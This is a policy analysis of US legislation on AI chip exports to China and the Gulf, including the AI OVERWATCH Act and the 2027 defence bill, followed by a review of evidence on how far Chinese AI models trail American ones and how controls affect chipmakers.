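The November 2026 rule on rented computing took effect three days after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed it, and BIS could withdraw it just as quickly. The Export Control Reform Act lets the executive decide which AI chips need a licence, for which countries, and how strictly officials review applications. President Trump used that authority to trade H20 licences for magnets in 2025 and to allow H200 sales to China in 2026. Congressional committees can obtain and publish licensing records, as one did in November, but BIS had approved the sales in those records at least six months earlier. To stop a sale that the President wants, Congress has to pass a law, which the President can veto.

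Four bills would change this in different ways. The table gives their position on 9 December 2026.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Stage | Effect on Gulf sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Senator Jim Banks | Passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators dropped it | None directly |
| Chip Security Act | Senator Tom Cotton, Representative Bill Huizenga | In the 2027 defence bill | Tracking of chips there |
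| AI OVERWATCH Act | Representative Brian Mast, Senators Banks and Elizabeth Warren | In the 2027 defence bill | As introduced, easier for American owners |
| Remote Access Security Act | Representative Mike Lawler | Passed the House in January 2026 | Only where Gulf data centres have Chinese customers |

### Priority for American buyers

The GAIN AI Act would bar companies from exporting advanced AI chips to China or another adversary while American customers are waiting for them. The Senate passed it by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, according to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*. Because the vote was on the whole defence bill, the margin is weak evidence of support for the chip measure. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB4456* also lists separate Senate and House versions, S. 3150 and H.R. 5885.

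According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia lobbied against the act with White House backing, and negotiators removed it from the final defence bill. Some of it survived in the H200 rule, which requires exporters to certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) credits the removed act with the rule's "core principles". But BIS can delete a condition in its own rule, while only Congress could have repealed the act.

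### Tracking chips and controlling rentals

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Faisal quotes Warren telling a Senate hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The requirement would help against smuggling in which servers go to a lawful buyer in Malaysia and then on to China. It would do less about rentals, because a rented chip stays in the same place whoever uses it. Inventory monitoring is weaker than location tracking if it relies on the owner to count the chips honestly.

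Nvidia has started doing something similar on its own. On 30 November 2026 it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. A smuggler is unlikely to install it, so it will mainly help honest customers prove that they still have their chips.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to chips, and so regulate rentals directly. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. BIS's November rule addressed rentals indirectly, by requiring a licence for chips going to data centres with large Chinese customers. With clear authority over rentals themselves, BIS could also restrict them at data centres that already have all the chips they need, and perhaps at data centres in the United States. The act would not oblige BIS to use this authority,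 so it would give the executive more discretion, whereas the other three bills would reduce it.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. The committee advanced the bill in January 2026, as w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act* (2026) reported. FastDemocracy's *AI OVERWATCH Act* lists Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, as a cosponsor.

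Mast's bill would give Congress 30 days to review each licence for AI chips going to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or to companies with a parent company there. The H20 falls below the ordinary thresholds for processing power, but the bill would still cover it because its memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second is above the 1,400 minimum in a separate test.

Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on 30 April. It adds a ban on chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 or more, the ceiling in the January rule, or a performance density of 21 or more. The H200 is just below the density limit, at 19.4, because it has a TPP of 15,832 and an area of 814 square millimetres. The ban also covers any controlled data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026, so Nvidia could not design another such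 chip for China. For chips below the ban, the Senate version keeps the 30-day wait but omits Mast's fast procedure for blocking a licence.

Both versions let a sale go ahead if Congress does nothing. In August 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, had proposed requiring Congress's approval instead. According to Congress.wiki's summary, his bill would require a joint resolution approving each shipment to China, with narrow exceptions.

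### How an H200 licence would have gone through Congress

If the original version of Mast's bill had been law, Nvidia's December 2025 application to sell H200s to Tencent would have gone as follows.

1. BIS would have had to refuse it at first. The bill bans all such licences until 14 days after the administration sends Congress a national security strategy on chip sales, for which it sets no deadline.
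2. Once the ban ended, Nvidia could have applied again, and BIS and the other departments would have reviewed the application.
3. At least 30 days before approving it, BIS would have sent it to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, with the number of chips, the buyer and the licence conditions.
4. BIS would have had to certify three things and attach its analysis: that it could verify and enforce safeguards against any support by Tencent for China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities; that American buyers would not go short of chips or components; and that the sale would not harm the American advantage in installed computing power.
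5. Congress would have had 30 days to pass a joint resolution against the sale. The Senate would have used the fast procedure for arms sales. In the House, the resolution would have had priority only after a committee had reported it.
6. Trump could have vetoed the resolution. Congress would then have needed two thirds of both chambers to override him before the 30 days were up.
7. If Congress had not blocked the sale by then, BIS could have issued the licence.

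The certifications could have been a bigger obstacle than the vote. The first covers what the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" do, even indirectly, and Tencent was on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Taken literally, the third would rule out almost any sale that increases China's computing power. But officials write the certifications themselves, and a single licence rarely seems to make a decisive difference. The Institute for Progress estimates that the 75,000 H200s BIS approved for Tencent would reduce the American lead in new computing power only from 31 times China's to 28 times. Many such licences together would reduce it much further.

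The vote would probably have changed little. Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a resolution of this kind. In 2019 it passed three such resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, but Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override him. Members would still have learned about the Tencent sale through the review before BIS approved it. Because the bill forbids general licences, BIS would have had to repeat the procedure for every application.

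Both versions would also cancel existing licences for China, including those under which Nvidia could otherwise resume its H200 sales.

### The defence bill for 2027

Supporters put the chip measures into the annual defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. A President who dislikes one provision has to weigh it against the whole military budget. In July 2026 a Senate amendment to the bill for fiscal year 2027 included three measures: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. *Tech* (2026), a news item reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reports that the amendment shortened the ban on the best chips from two years to 18 months, that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three measures, and that the administration had not yet taken a public position. Banks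 presented his bill as Trump's own policy written into law.

China's government denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia and AMD pressed the Trump administration to remove or soften them, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last senior lawmaker whose consent the measures needed. He agreed on 3 December, shortly before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to his committee. Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang also said that China should be able to buy older generations of chips so that it stays dependent on American technology, according to Techkoll's *Förslag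 till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). A ban on Blackwells that still allows H200 sales fits that position well, and does Nvidia little harm while Trump refuses to license Blackwells for China.

House Republicans released the text on 8 December as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It runs to more than 4,000 pages, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) confirms that it takes language from all three acts. Faisal had described the agreed measures a few days earlier:

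- a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern
- a 30-day period in which Congress could block licences for other advanced chips
- provisions, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres
- location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad
- limits on sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment in China, with 150 days for allies to match them

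Negotiators softened the last of these, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban. The company expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

The House Rules Committee was due to take up the bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. If Trump signed it that month, the ban would last until at least June 2028, about seven months before his term ends.

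### Easier exports for American companies in the Gulf

Both versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced, would loosen the rules for Saudi Arabia. A "trusted United States person" could send advanced chips there without a licence, as long as it or a subsidiary owned and controlled the chips. Amazon could install GB300s in Riyadh as freely as it can in Abu Dhabi. Humain would still need licences for its own chips, even those it rents to American companies.

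A trusted company would have to meet security standards, pass annual audits and keep at least half its computing power in the United States. The Diffusion Rule also required companies to keep half in the United States, but it capped the share in each middle-tier country at 7 per cent. Without that cap, a company with the equivalent of two million H100s could put up to a million of them in Saudi Arabia instead of 140,000, unless BIS added a limit. The exemption is not in Banks' summary of the July version, so it may have been dropped in the negotiations.

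### The case for control by Congress and the case against it

Supporters compare chips to weapons. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for a tougher policy on China, notes that Congress has reviewed arms sales in this way since 1976. Advanced chips can also help an adversary's armed forces. A ban written into law would, while it remained in force, prevent reversals like the one over the H20 in 2025.

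The bills would also require the administration, before approving any sale, to assess whether China would slow its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips. The case for selling depends heavily on the answer. The public might not see the assessment, because the bills would require the administration to send it to Congress but not to publish it.

The bills would do less to stop the government from trading security for money. Neither version of the AI OVERWATCH Act forbids the 25 per cent tariff on H200s. Officials would have to defend each sale on security grounds, but the Treasury could still profit from it.

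Opponents object to putting chip controls in the defence bill as well as to the controls themselves. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, asked Congress to leave them out to avoid harming the American industry. Members who vote on 4,000 pages at once can hardly give a few technical provisions much attention.

Delay is a weaker objection, because the wait is only 30 days, or 60 in the Senate version for applications that reach Congress in summer. BIS and Beijing already spent much longer than that on the H200.

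Technical change is a more serious problem, because a ceiling of 21,000 TPP may make little sense once Huawei sells a better chip in large numbers. BIS could adjust the thresholds, but it would have to wait 18 months after submitting its strategy under the House version, or 24 months under the Senate's, and would need a majority vote of the departments on its Operating Committee. The defence bill partly solves this by limiting its ban to 18 months, which would make Congress look at the question again.

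The President would also lose some of the bargaining room he used in the rare-earth talks of 2025. Under the terms Faisal describes, Trump could still offer China H200s, subject to review by Congress, but not Blackwells. This ban could strengthen American negotiators, because China would have less reason to withhold minerals in the hope of getting Blackwells, but they would also have less to offer in an emergency.

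## What the record to December 2026 shows about controls and the AI race

The case for or against chip sales depends on predictions that each side made in 2025, whether the President or Congress makes the decision. Opponents expected a shortage of chips to hold Chinese developers back. Supporters expected American chips to keep buyers away from Huawei, and thought that losing Chinese sales would deprive American chipmakers of revenue they needed for research. By December 2026 there was some evidence on each prediction, but most of it was limited because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed under a different policy.

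### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Testers usually measure the gap by giving a Chinese model a set of tasks, finding the first American model that did equally well, and counting the time between the two. Many measures compare "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This roughly compares the two countries because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

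The smallest recent figure for how far open models lag behind closed ones comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), which uses a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model by then scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that customers could already use the model over the internet on 23 October, and counting from that date gives a lag of 52 days.

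Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model on its cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That lag is longer than the one on Epoch's general index, where open models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, measured the longest lag. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects. To combine the results, it used a statistical model from school testing, which treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions:

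probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the ability of the AI model and δ is the difficulty of the task. CAISI chose the values that best fitted all the results, then put the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 has odds of 10^(460 ÷ 400), or about 14 to 1 (a 93 per cent chance). DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

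DeepSeek's own results put the same model about two months behind. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. On a public test of competition mathematics, DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test of translating programs into another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a gap of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or by accident, so private tests are better evidence of how the model handles new work.

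Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models for cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models with older closed ones, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered one of the Chinese models in more detail.

| Tester and subject | Chinese model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, general, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
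| CAISI, general, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| CAISI, cybersecurity, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| AISI, cybersecurity, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, general, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 3 |

A single release can greatly change the impression of America's lead. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 and beat the best American models in a test of building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials and companies had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest American models at cyber tasks. Both results can be right, because a model's ability can vary widely between kinds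 of work.

The measures also show different trends. AISI found that the cyber gap, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had narrowed. Epoch's estimate of the general gap grew slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four. The LessWrong analysis found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek's R1, and has been wider since.

This evidence doesn't show the effect of the decision to sell H200s, because most of the models in the table came out before ByteDance and Tencent received their first licensed deliveries in August 2026. Those models depended on chips that Chinese companies had bought earlier, smuggled or rented abroad. After four years of controls, China lags by several months. Huang's side can argue that the controls failed because China is still close behind, while Feith's side can argue that China would have caught up if it had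 been able to buy as many chips as it wanted. Deciding between these arguments would require knowing how good Chinese models would have been without the controls.

### Unreleased models and copied answers

The comparisons use models that the public can buy or download, but American companies also have better private ones, and Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier with those. On a test of writing software exploits that CAISI ran in July, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations, scored 57. GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, scored 41, and GLM-5.2 scored 21. Public models are the right comparison for a business choosing a product, but private ones matter more for national security, where the American lead is probably longer than the table shows. Chinese companies may be holding models back as well, so the size of the error is unknown.

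Copying has the opposite effect on what the figures mean. In "distillation", a developer trains its model on answers collected from a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, drew on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for the chip controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

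The Decoder thought Kimi K3's weak cyber results fitted the accusation. One possible reason is that American models refuse many requests to attack software, which leaves fewer such answers to copy. But Moonshot may have trained the model less on these tasks.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, lets a company match an existing level of ability with much less computing power than it first took to reach. It is less useful for overtaking the original model. A small gap between Chinese and American models therefore doesn't prove that computing power is unimportant, because some Chinese developers may be staying close by distilling models built with American computing power. The small gap still matters for policy, because a distilled model can write code or help with a cyberattack as well as one trained from scratch. If copying keeps China only a few months behind, chip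 controls alone achieve less than their supporters hope.

### What Chinese developers report about chip shortages

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its 2025 paper on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to training with less computing power than the leading closed models used.

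In 2026 the shortage began to affect customers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to Kimi K3 within four days of its release because it lacked the computing power to serve them, according to Shen (2026) in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. In November DeepSeek cut off long conversations with users who did not pay. Those users also faced daily limits and a cap on how much text they could enter, according to Lim (2026) in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*.

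Turning away customers can also slow the development of later models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes the long-term contest between open and closed models as mainly economic, with revenue paying for further investment. Moonshot could not serve people who wanted to pay for its product, so it lost revenue that it could have invested in later models.

These episodes are good evidence that the companies were short of chips at the time, but weaker evidence that American controls caused the shortage. AI companies in the United States, which faced no export controls, have also limited their users when demand exceeded the capacity of their data centres. Moonshot charged 40 per cent less for Kimi K3 than Anthropic did for Opus 4.8, according to Axios, and a higher price would have reduced demand. The Chinese government added to the shortage by holding back import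 permits for H200s that Washington had already approved for export.

Z.ai's delay shows how hard it is to separate the effects of chip controls from other causes. The company had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation and thought the November rule on rented computing could push the release into 2027. The rule's effect was therefore still a forecast, as was Moonshot's warning that it might need a year or more between major releases if it lost all its overseas computing.

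The sources also have their own interests. A Chinese developer that blames American controls for a late model avoids blaming its engineers, and it may win cheaper computing from its government. A company looking for investors has reason to play down the effect of the controls. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large. If that is right, Z.ai found a way to save computing power when it could not get more. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) expected the chip controls and the distillation crackdown together to put Chinese models up to nine months behind. CAISI had already measured a gap almost that large in April, before the new rule or the crackdown could have much affected the models it tested.

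### Studies of earlier export controls

Economists have better tools for measuring how controls affect individual companies. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, uses supply-chain data to identify American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. It tracks these companies' share prices, sales relationships and accounts before and after the controls.

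The researchers used an event study for the share prices, estimating how each share would normally have moved with the market and comparing that with its actual movement around the announcement. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent more than expected. Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls*, the researchers' short account of the study, puts the average loss of market value at $857 million per supplier and the total at $130 billion, which implies about 150 suppliers.

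The affected companies also became less profitable, employed fewer people and borrowed less from banks. They became more likely to break off relations with Chinese customers, including some not under controls, and the study found no sign that they replaced those customers by moving their supply chains home or to friendly countries. In the revised version, Crosignani and colleagues conclude that controls impose significant costs on the companies that produce "the very technologies these policies intend to protect". This supports the chipmakers' general complaint about controls.

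However, a fall in market value reflects investors' forecasts, which can be wrong. The study also measures only what the controls cost American suppliers, not their benefits. A policy that cost $130 billion could be worth it if it delayed a dangerous military technology, while a policy could be useless even if it cost very little.

The evidence on how China responded is less precise. The researchers point to signs that after the controls, China increased its own innovation and bought similar technology from companies outside the United States. If so, the controls reduced American suppliers' sales without denying China the goods. This matters much more for products with many foreign makers than for AI chips, because the foreign direct product rule also covers foreign chip designs. A Chinese buyer that cannot get an Nvidia chip can buy from Huawei, rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, but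 it has no lawful Japanese or European equivalent.

The same method would be hard to apply to AI chips. The study could compare suppliers whose customers came under controls with other suppliers, but the October 2022 controls applied to every AI developer in China at once, so there is no similar Chinese company with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips for comparison. Comparing China before and after the controls does not help much either, because OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month and demand for AI chips rose everywhere. A researcher could compare Chinese companies that stocked up on chips before the controls with those that did not, but the ones that stocked up were probably also richer and better managed.

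### Nvidia's revenue and research spending

Nvidia's results provide a nearly direct test of the claim that American chipmakers need the Chinese market to pay for research. Its H20 sales in China stopped almost completely in 2025, and it reports its research spending every quarter.

| Quarter to | H20 sales in China | Total revenue | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $44.1 billion | $4.0 billion |
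| July 2025 | None | $46.7 billion | $4.3 billion |
| October 2025 | About $50 million | $57.0 billion | $4.7 billion |

Nvidia's research spending rose by 18 per cent in six months while its H20 business disappeared. A year later, in the quarter to October 2026, its revenue had doubled again to $115.8 billion. Licensed Hopper chips for China accounted for only $2.4 billion of that.

Nvidia might have spent still more on research if it had kept the Chinese business. In the quarter to July 2025, it spent about 9 per cent of its revenue on research and missed out on $8 billion of planned H20 sales. As a rough upper estimate, spending the same share of that $8 billion would have raised its research budget by about $0.7 billion, or one sixth. But Nvidia returned more than twice as much to its shareholders that quarter as it spent on research, so it could have found $0.7 billion without China.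 The number of good engineers it could hire, and how quickly TSMC could turn designs into chips, probably limited its research more than money did.

The argument is more plausible for AMD because it is much smaller. The controls on its MI308 chip cost it about $800 million in unsellable stock in 2025. Even so, its quarterly research spending rose from about $1.7 billion in the first quarter to $2.1 billion in the third.

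Both companies were luckier than the average supplier in the New York Fed study. They lost China while American cloud companies were buying nearly every AI chip they could get, so other customers made up for the lost sales. If that demand fell, the loss of China would hurt more, and a chipmaker might cut research. Quarterly accounts also cannot measure the danger Huang worries about most, that Huawei will grow in a protected Chinese market and later compete with Nvidia elsewhere. But the two companies' accounts from 2025 to 2026 give no support to their claim that losing Chinese sales would reduce American research.

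Nvidia still received about $11 billion from customers in mainland China and Hong Kong in the autumn quarter of 2026. Its accounts are therefore better evidence of the effects of losing its data-centre business there than of the effects of a complete break with China.

### Whether American chips keep buyers from Huawei

The remaining claim is that companies that buy American chips will stay with them and leave Huawei without customers. Some evidence from China supports the first part. Chinese developers have gone to great trouble to use Nvidia chips, through foreign data centres, subsidiaries and smugglers, rather than wait for Huawei's. DeepSeek could not finish training its R2 model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia. Chinese models also still run well on American hardware. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on Nvidia chips, including H200s and the newer B200s, and reproduced the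 developers' scores on the tests it checked.

This doesn't show whether the developers stay with Nvidia for its software or its hardware. If Huawei's chips were as fast and as plentiful as Nvidia's, Chinese companies might put up with rewriting their code. A model that runs well on Nvidia chips may also run just as well on Huawei's, so CAISI's experience doesn't prove that the developers depend on Nvidia.

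Little evidence supports the second half of the claim, that purchases from Nvidia take business from Huawei. Chinese companies bought H800s, H20s and H200s in large numbers between 2023 and 2026, yet Huawei had more orders than it could fill. The opposite claim, that American controls created Huawei's AI business, is just as hard to prove. The controls surely raised demand for Huawei's chips, but the Chinese government had been funding a domestic chip industry since well before 2022, and it kept restricting Nvidia's sales after the United States relaxed its controls.

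The Gulf buyers that turned away from Huawei did so because the US government asked them to. G42 agreed to remove its Huawei equipment while it was negotiating for American chips, and Humain promised not to buy from Huawei. These are the clearest cases in which Huawei lost a customer because of American chips, and the government secured both commitments by setting conditions before it approved the sales. The supporters' theory is instead that buyers would come to depend on American software, so no promise would be necessary.

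The promises also fall short of the slogan of keeping China out of the Middle East, because Saudi Arabia can fill its data centres with Nvidia chips and still buy some of its cloud services and AI models from China. Humain's promise does not bind other Saudi companies or ministries. Aramco has spoken openly about using DeepSeek's models, and Huawei opened a group of cloud data centres in Riyadh in 2023.

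Huawei had little to offer when the Gulf governments chose their suppliers, so Saudi Arabia might have bought from Nvidia under almost any American policy, including the Diffusion Rule's quotas. The Gulf governments' loyalty to American suppliers will be easier to judge if Huawei one day has hundreds of thousands of good chips to export and Humain needs to replace its first GB300s.
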